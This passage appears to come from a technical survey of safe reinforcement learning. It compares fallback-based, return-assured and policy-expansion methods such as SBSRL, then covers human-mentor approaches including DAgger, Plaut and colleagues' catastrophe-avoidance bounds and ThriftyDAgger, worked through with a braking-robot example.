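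They tested the method with five random seeds on two simple tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a four-by-four grid while avoiding holes. The learned policy outperformed the behaviour policy and converged faster than standard Q-learning did on data from the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and angles above 9° counted as unsafe. With a choice of two actions, the method reached optimal performance, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. Among policies that balanced the pole for all 500 steps, those learned by the method had the smallest maximum angles.

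In the two most restricted settings, however, the learned policy was overly cautious and earned little reward. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy, and note that some of the other methods benefited from extrapolating beyond the data. The restriction therefore reduces reward most when the safe data cover too little. The learner can't fix this by training longer on the same data, and it collects no data of its own.

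### Going only where a return is assured

A learner can collect its own data without putting the fallback in unfamiliar states if it goes only where it is sure it can get back. The fallback takes over once the system has returned to known states. Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of states in which the fallback is known to work, and $\mathcal P$ the set of safe states in which the agent can predict the effect of its actions. The agent can then work outwards:

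$$\mathcal R_0=\mathcal K,\qquad \mathcal R_{i+1}=\mathcal R_i\cup\big\{s\in\mathcal P:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal R_i \text{ with certainty}\big\}.$$

The agent may enter only states in one of these sets. It can use any policy to return, so the fallback doesn't have to be able to bring it back. Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy serves a similar purpose, but it relies on a learned estimate of whether the reset will succeed.

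Suppose the braking robot has driven only at speeds up to 1 m/s. It can accelerate to 1.2 m/s on a clear stretch of floor, brake back to 1 m/s, and measure how well the brakes worked. If it raises the top speed by 0.2 m/s at each stage, it reaches 4 m/s after 15 stages and never extrapolates by more than 0.2 m/s at a time. If the wheels lock above 2 m/s, the problem appears at 2.2 m/s, where the robot needs much less room to stop than at 4 m/s.

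This approach needs a fallback that works in the known states. It also needs accurate predictions about the states just beyond them, because the robot has to decide that it can return before it has tried. Random outcomes are another problem, because even a small risk of getting stuck on each trip adds up.

The requirement can also exclude useful behaviour that is safe. Suppose a delivery robot can drive down a low step but can't climb back up. It will never go down unless it has another way back, even if its destination is at the bottom and the ground there is level and empty. Engineers would have to add that ground to the known set themselves, perhaps after testing the fallback there.

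Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016) developed early methods of this kind for environments with a finite number of states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups both with methods that have strong guarantees but don't scale well to continuous problems. A continuous system may never return to exactly the same state, so the agent needs some rule for when two states are close enough to count as the same.

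### Expanding from a set of safe policies

Vignola and colleagues expand a set of policies instead of a set of states. Their algorithm, SBSRL, assumes that at least one policy stays within the cost budget by some margin under every model that fits the prior knowledge. It also assumes a known limit on the initial model's error. The algorithm never switches to a fallback during an episode. The initial safe policies guarantee that it always has a safe policy to run.

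SBSRL randomly draws $M$ possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every one of them. After each episode, it trims the versions to fit the new data. This makes their predictions more similar, so more policies pass. Among the passing policies that would visit states where the model is uncertain enough, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. When no passing policy would visit such states, it stops exploring and returns the best policy it has found.

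For the safety proof, at least one sampled version has to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. The number of samples needed for this with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_{\mathcal S}(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $d_{\mathcal S}$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits the error of the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, two state variables require about 1,200 samples and seven require about 4 billion. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes and usually five neural networks for larger problems. The neural-network version has no safety guarantee.

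The proof also reduces the budget by $\zeta\sqrt{d_{\mathcal S}}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the noise in the environment. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, an error of 0.0001 reduces the budget by 20. A budget of 25 would fall to 5.

The algorithm converges to the best policy it can reach by gradually changing the initial safe policies while every intermediate policy meets the budget by a margin. This can rule out better policies. Suppose a fixed-wing drone has to pass a mast, its initial policy passes on the left, and it has no room to turn back or climb. Every gradual change to a route on the right goes through a policy that hits the mast, so the algorithm will never find the right-hand route, even if it is faster. A ground robot wouldn't have this problem, because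 the algorithm could gradually slow the robot's policy to a standstill, change its direction, and speed it up again.

SBSRL can learn some behaviour that SOOPER can't, such as swerving at 4 m/s when an obstacle is 3 m away and the fallback only brakes. SBSRL could accept a policy with this swerve if the robot avoided the obstacle in every sampled model of the dynamics. But if all the models overestimated the tyres' grip, the robot would crash with no fallback to intervene.

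In simulation, SBSRL with Gaussian processes stayed within the budget throughout training on a pendulum and a cart-and-pole task, with five random seeds, and earned near-optimal reward. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also converged faster than two variants of an earlier method, ActSafe, that only explored for their first three or five episodes. Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL with neural networks on five larger simulated tasks, running each 25 times. It stayed safe during online training and, by their account, earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER.

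They also tested SBSRL on the same kind of remote-controlled race car that Wendl and colleagues used for SOOPER. They first recorded 25,000 real transitions with a safe but suboptimal policy, then let SBSRL learn for 75 episodes, and repeated this with three random seeds. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed minor contact. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while checking only the average prediction led to higher costs. The test is therefore good evidence that SBSRL can limit how hard a car hits things, but not that it can prevent contact altogether.

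### What the restrictions cost

The differences are easiest to see for the braking robot, whose fallback has only ever driven at 1 m/s.

| Restriction | Assumption that suffices | Main cost | Can the robot learn to drive at 4 m/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback runs for whole episodes (Bura and colleagues) | The fallback's expected cost from the start is known and below the budget. | A very long initial phase without improvement | Yes, once the cost estimates are tight enough |
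| Fallback starts the episode (Li and colleagues) | The fallback earns more than the minimum from the start. | Lower reward early in training | Yes, but the minimum reward has to account for collisions |
| Only safe behaviour supplies data (Lim and colleagues) | The behaviour policy never leaves the safe set and varies its actions. | Low reward if the data cover too little | Only if the behaviour policy sometimes drives that fast |
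| Every trip has an assured return | The fallback works in known states, and predictions hold just beyond them. | Slow expansion, and no one-way moves | Yes, in small stages and with room to brake |
| Policies expand from a safe set (Vignola and colleagues) | Some policy is safe under every plausible model, and the model's error has a known limit. | Heavy computation, and a budget reduced by a safety margin | Yes, if a series of small, safe changes leads there |

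DOPE, EpsMix, StepMix and SBSRL all choose a policy before the episode begins and follow it to the end, so the fallback never has to act in an unfamiliar state, but the robot can't switch policies if something unexpected happens. If a person steps into the corridor and the data contain no such event, the robot's response depends entirely on the policy already in control. A check at every step could trigger the brakes, but the fallback would then take over at 4 m/s, a speed at which it has never driven.

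## Asking a human in the states the agent reaches

When someone steps into the corridor and the fallback has never driven at 4 m/s, a person may know better than the fallback what to do. But a person can only answer about the agent's current state or one the agent has recorded, whereas a program can query a stored policy in imagined states, as predictive shielding does. Every question also takes up the person's time, and the answer may come late or be wrong.

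### Labels for the learner's own states

A policy that imitates an expert's recorded driving may be lost after its first mistake, because the recordings don't cover what comes next. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues developed, gets labels for those states too. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner drives, with the expert in control at some randomly chosen steps.
2. The expert labels every visited state with the action they would take there.
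3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the driving policy in round $i$ as a mixture, $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi_i$ the learner. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the average of the expert's share $\beta_i$ over all rounds has to approach zero. Most of the later data therefore come from the learner's own driving.

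This can make the error grow linearly with the length of the episode instead of quadratically. Suppose the trained policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states it visits itself. Suppose also that one wrong action costs at most $u$ more than the expert's action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now compare an episode in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest with one in which the learner controls one step more. The expected costs differ by at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement at that step. Adding up the differences for all $T$ steps gives

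$$\text{extra cost}\le u\,\epsilon\,T.$$

With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=2$, the extra cost is at most 0.2. For a copy with the same error rate that never recovers from its first mistake, the extra cost is about 4.9.

But $u$ depends on how well the expert recovers from the learner's mistakes. If nobody can recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to $\epsilon T^2$, or 10 in this example, so the quadratic limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved can apply to DAgger as well. The linear bound therefore assumes that the expert can recover in states they might never have reached alone, which is the same assumption made about fallback policies.

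Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on both. The learner could make mistakes in both games without doing harm.

### When one mistake is final

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees an input $x_t$ at each step $t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so a high average payoff isn't enough.

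The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the share of steps with a question also approaches zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All it learns comes from the mentor's answers.

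To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that following the mentor's answer for a similar input $x'$ is almost as safe as following the answer for $x$:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Even this is not enough in general. For any algorithm that asks less and less often, they prove that there are environments in which it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Local generalization keeps the risk of each wrong action small, but the risks add up. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $L=1$. A wrong action then carries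 an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections have no answer, and guessing there leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then roughly one in 80,000. If the agent asks more questions, there is still an environment with enough sections to defeat it, as long as the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "brake when the distance is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at the larger of two distances but not at the smaller. The theorem applies if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are spread out, so that no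 group of them is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the theorem instead requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite, but it is infinite for threshold rules.

The algorithm gives a weight to each of many candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree. At every step, it draws a candidate according to the weights and finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended the action that candidate proposes. If that input is too far away, the agent asks for help. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. With $L=0.1$ per metre and a maximum distance of 1 cm, each mistake reduces safety by at most 0.1 percentage points, so 20 mistakes reduce it by at most two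 percentage points.

### Irreversible environments

This regret compares the agent and the mentor on the agent's own inputs. Suppose the braking robot has reached 4 m/s with an obstacle 3 m ahead. The mentor would brake and still crash. The robot does the same, so it incurs no regret for the crash. The comparison misses the earlier mistake of driving into that state, unless the designer counts entering it as the catastrophe.

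Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, fix this by letting the mentor and the agent each run separately from the same starting state. If $s_t^m$ are the states the mentor reaches, the regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A mentor who cruises at 1 m/s keeps collecting reward, while a wrecked robot collects none, so the crash now counts in full. Nobody resets the agent, and some states may have no way back. The proof converts one kind of algorithm into another in three stages:

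1. It starts with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it sees the correct answer at every step. Showing it the answer at only $k$ randomly chosen steps, on average, increases the bound on its mistakes in a controlled way.
2. Adding the distance test turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. Any algorithm that can do this for every possible definition of catastrophe also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. This stage doesn't change the algorithm.

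The third stage works because "catastrophe" can mean failing to reach any given set of states that the mentor would have reached. An agent that avoids all such catastrophes must reach much the same states as the mentor.

With $n$ variables describing the state, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and, for the regret, a logarithmic factor. For a robot with two variables, distance and speed, the exponent is 5/6. A million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second, would then allow 100,000 questions, which is one every second. The share of steps with a question would fall to 1% only after $10^{12}$ steps, or about 3,000 years. With nine variables, the agent could ask at half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues concede that these bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and that the algorithm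 isn't ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recorded data to help a lot, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole state space.

The similarity condition is also stricter than in the 2024 model. Copying the mentor's answer from a nearby state may change the probability of any set of next states by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. For the braking robot, raw distance and speed don't satisfy this. Suppose that at 4 m/s the mentor holds speed with 4.50 m free and brakes with 4.49 m free. After one step of 0.1 s, braking leaves the robot 0.2 m/s slower than holding speed. Even if random variation in the speed had a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the probabilities of some outcomes would differ by 0.38, so $L$ would have to be at least 38 per metre. As the two states get closer together, the required $L$ grows without limit.

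Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case where the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They argue that a better encoding would make spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm dissimilar. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it needs the exact distance to the nearest earlier question, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. The image-based detectors that rated a newly opened room as familiar were far from perfect. An encoding that places braking states far from holding states already contains much of what the robot was supposed to learn from the mentor.

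### Must the mentor act well where only the agent goes?

Under the 2024 definition, the guarantee is useful only if the mentor is safe, because an agent that is nearly as safe as a very unsafe mentor in unfamiliar states can still be very unsafe. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe on the inputs the agent meets, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

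Under the 2025 definition, the mentor doesn't have to act well there. The proof shows that, at every step $t$ and for every set of states $X$,

$$\big|\Pr(s_t\in X)-\Pr(s_t^m\in X)\big|\le \rho_T,$$

where $\rho_T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows. If the mentor never drives faster than 1 m/s, the probability that the robot is driving faster at any given step is at most $\rho_T$. Bad advice at 4 m/s then does little damage because the robot is hardly ever there to receive it. The mentor still has to follow one fixed policy in every state, however, and local generalization has to hold in every state too. A person who gives different answers on different days, or guesses when unsure, doesn't fit the model.

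The same inequality means that the robot won't learn to drive at 4 m/s. It becomes self-sufficient by behaving like its mentor, whereas SOOPER's learner is meant to outperform its fallback. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent reaches optimal reward with a suboptimal mentor. That mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the optimal one, and the result covers only a finite number of states and possible environments. In the robot's case, the mentor would sometimes have to drive at 4 m/s. A learner that goes beyond anything its mentor does will ask for help in states outside the mentor's experience, so the quality of the mentor's answers there matters again.

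### Rationing the questions

Practical methods rely less on theory and try to make good use of limited human time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a person in novel states, where policies trained on different samples of the human's data disagree, and in risky states, where a learned critic estimates that the robot probably won't finish the task. A familiar state can still be risky, for example when the robot is threading a ring over a peg.

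The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each exceeded by 1% of the previously visited states. In one experiment, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and the estimated risk is below its median, so interventions are fewer but longer.

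On the ring task in simulation, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. The robot succeeded in 57 attempts when trained with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to step in. It succeeded in 24 when trained with SafeDAgger, which requests help when it predicts a large disagreement with the human, the same number as with plain imitation. With a person available, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. On a cable-routing task with a surgical robot using camera images, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. Leaving out either the novelty test or the risk test reduced the success rate on the ring task to 49%, so each test seems to catch states that the other misses.

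Whether this saves human time depends on how long the human takes to switch attention. In successful training episodes, SafeDAgger needed 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions on average, while ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions. If switching to the robot and back takes more than about eight steps, ThriftyDAgger takes less human time in total.

Hoque and colleagues also had 10 people each supervise three simulated robots for 350 steps. With the three methods in which robots request help, participants played a memory card game between requests, while with HG-DAgger they watched the robots continuously.

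| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer interventions) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who watched the robots all the time got less done than people whom ThriftyDAgger interrupted. Hoque and colleagues suspect that monitoring several robots at once is too difficult. This small study covers only one task, but it gives a reason not to rely on a supervisor to notice danger unprompted.

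### Late answers, queues and inexperienced mentors

In that study, a robot waiting for help took no actions, so a slow response delayed it but didn't make it less safe. A moving vehicle can't safely wait that way. The mentor in both of Plaut and colleagues' models answers before the agent's next action, which for the braking robot means within 0.1 s. If a person needed 2 s to look up and start braking, the robot, moving at 4 m/s, would have to call for help at least 12 m from the obstacle. If the person needed 5 s, the distance would be at least 24 m.

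It is usually better for the robot to stop first and ask afterwards. Braking deals with the immediate danger and gives the mentor a minute to decide how to continue. This still works only if the fallback can stop the robot in time and the robot can wait safely where it stops. Cruise's car began to pull over almost as soon as it had stopped, so no remote worker could have checked its camera images before it moved again.

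Requests can also come all at once, as they did when Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. Suppose each of 100 warehouse robots needs help 2% of the time. If the requests are independent, six people are enough more than 99% of the time. But if someone polishes the floor and the wheels begin to slip, all 100 robots may ask at once. ThriftyDAgger's budget wouldn't prevent this, because its thresholds come from states the robots have already visited. Raising the thresholds would shorten the queue, but it would leave robots without help in the states that triggered the requests. Staff could instead give one answer to every robot in a similar state, which is much faster, but a wrong answer would then affect the whole fleet.

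Hoque and colleagues warn that human advice can be unreliable when the robot is in states very different from those the person would visit, because it is hard to judge the right action without interacting with the environment. Letting the person take control shows them what their corrections do, but they then have to learn how the robot behaves while it is in trouble.

Engineers can give mentors that practice beforehand, in a simulator or at 4 m/s in an empty hall, and record how often they recover from states in which the learner would ask for help. A mentor has a feasible set like any other fallback, and measuring it takes a fair amount of testing. ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes out of 20, for example, are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 14%.
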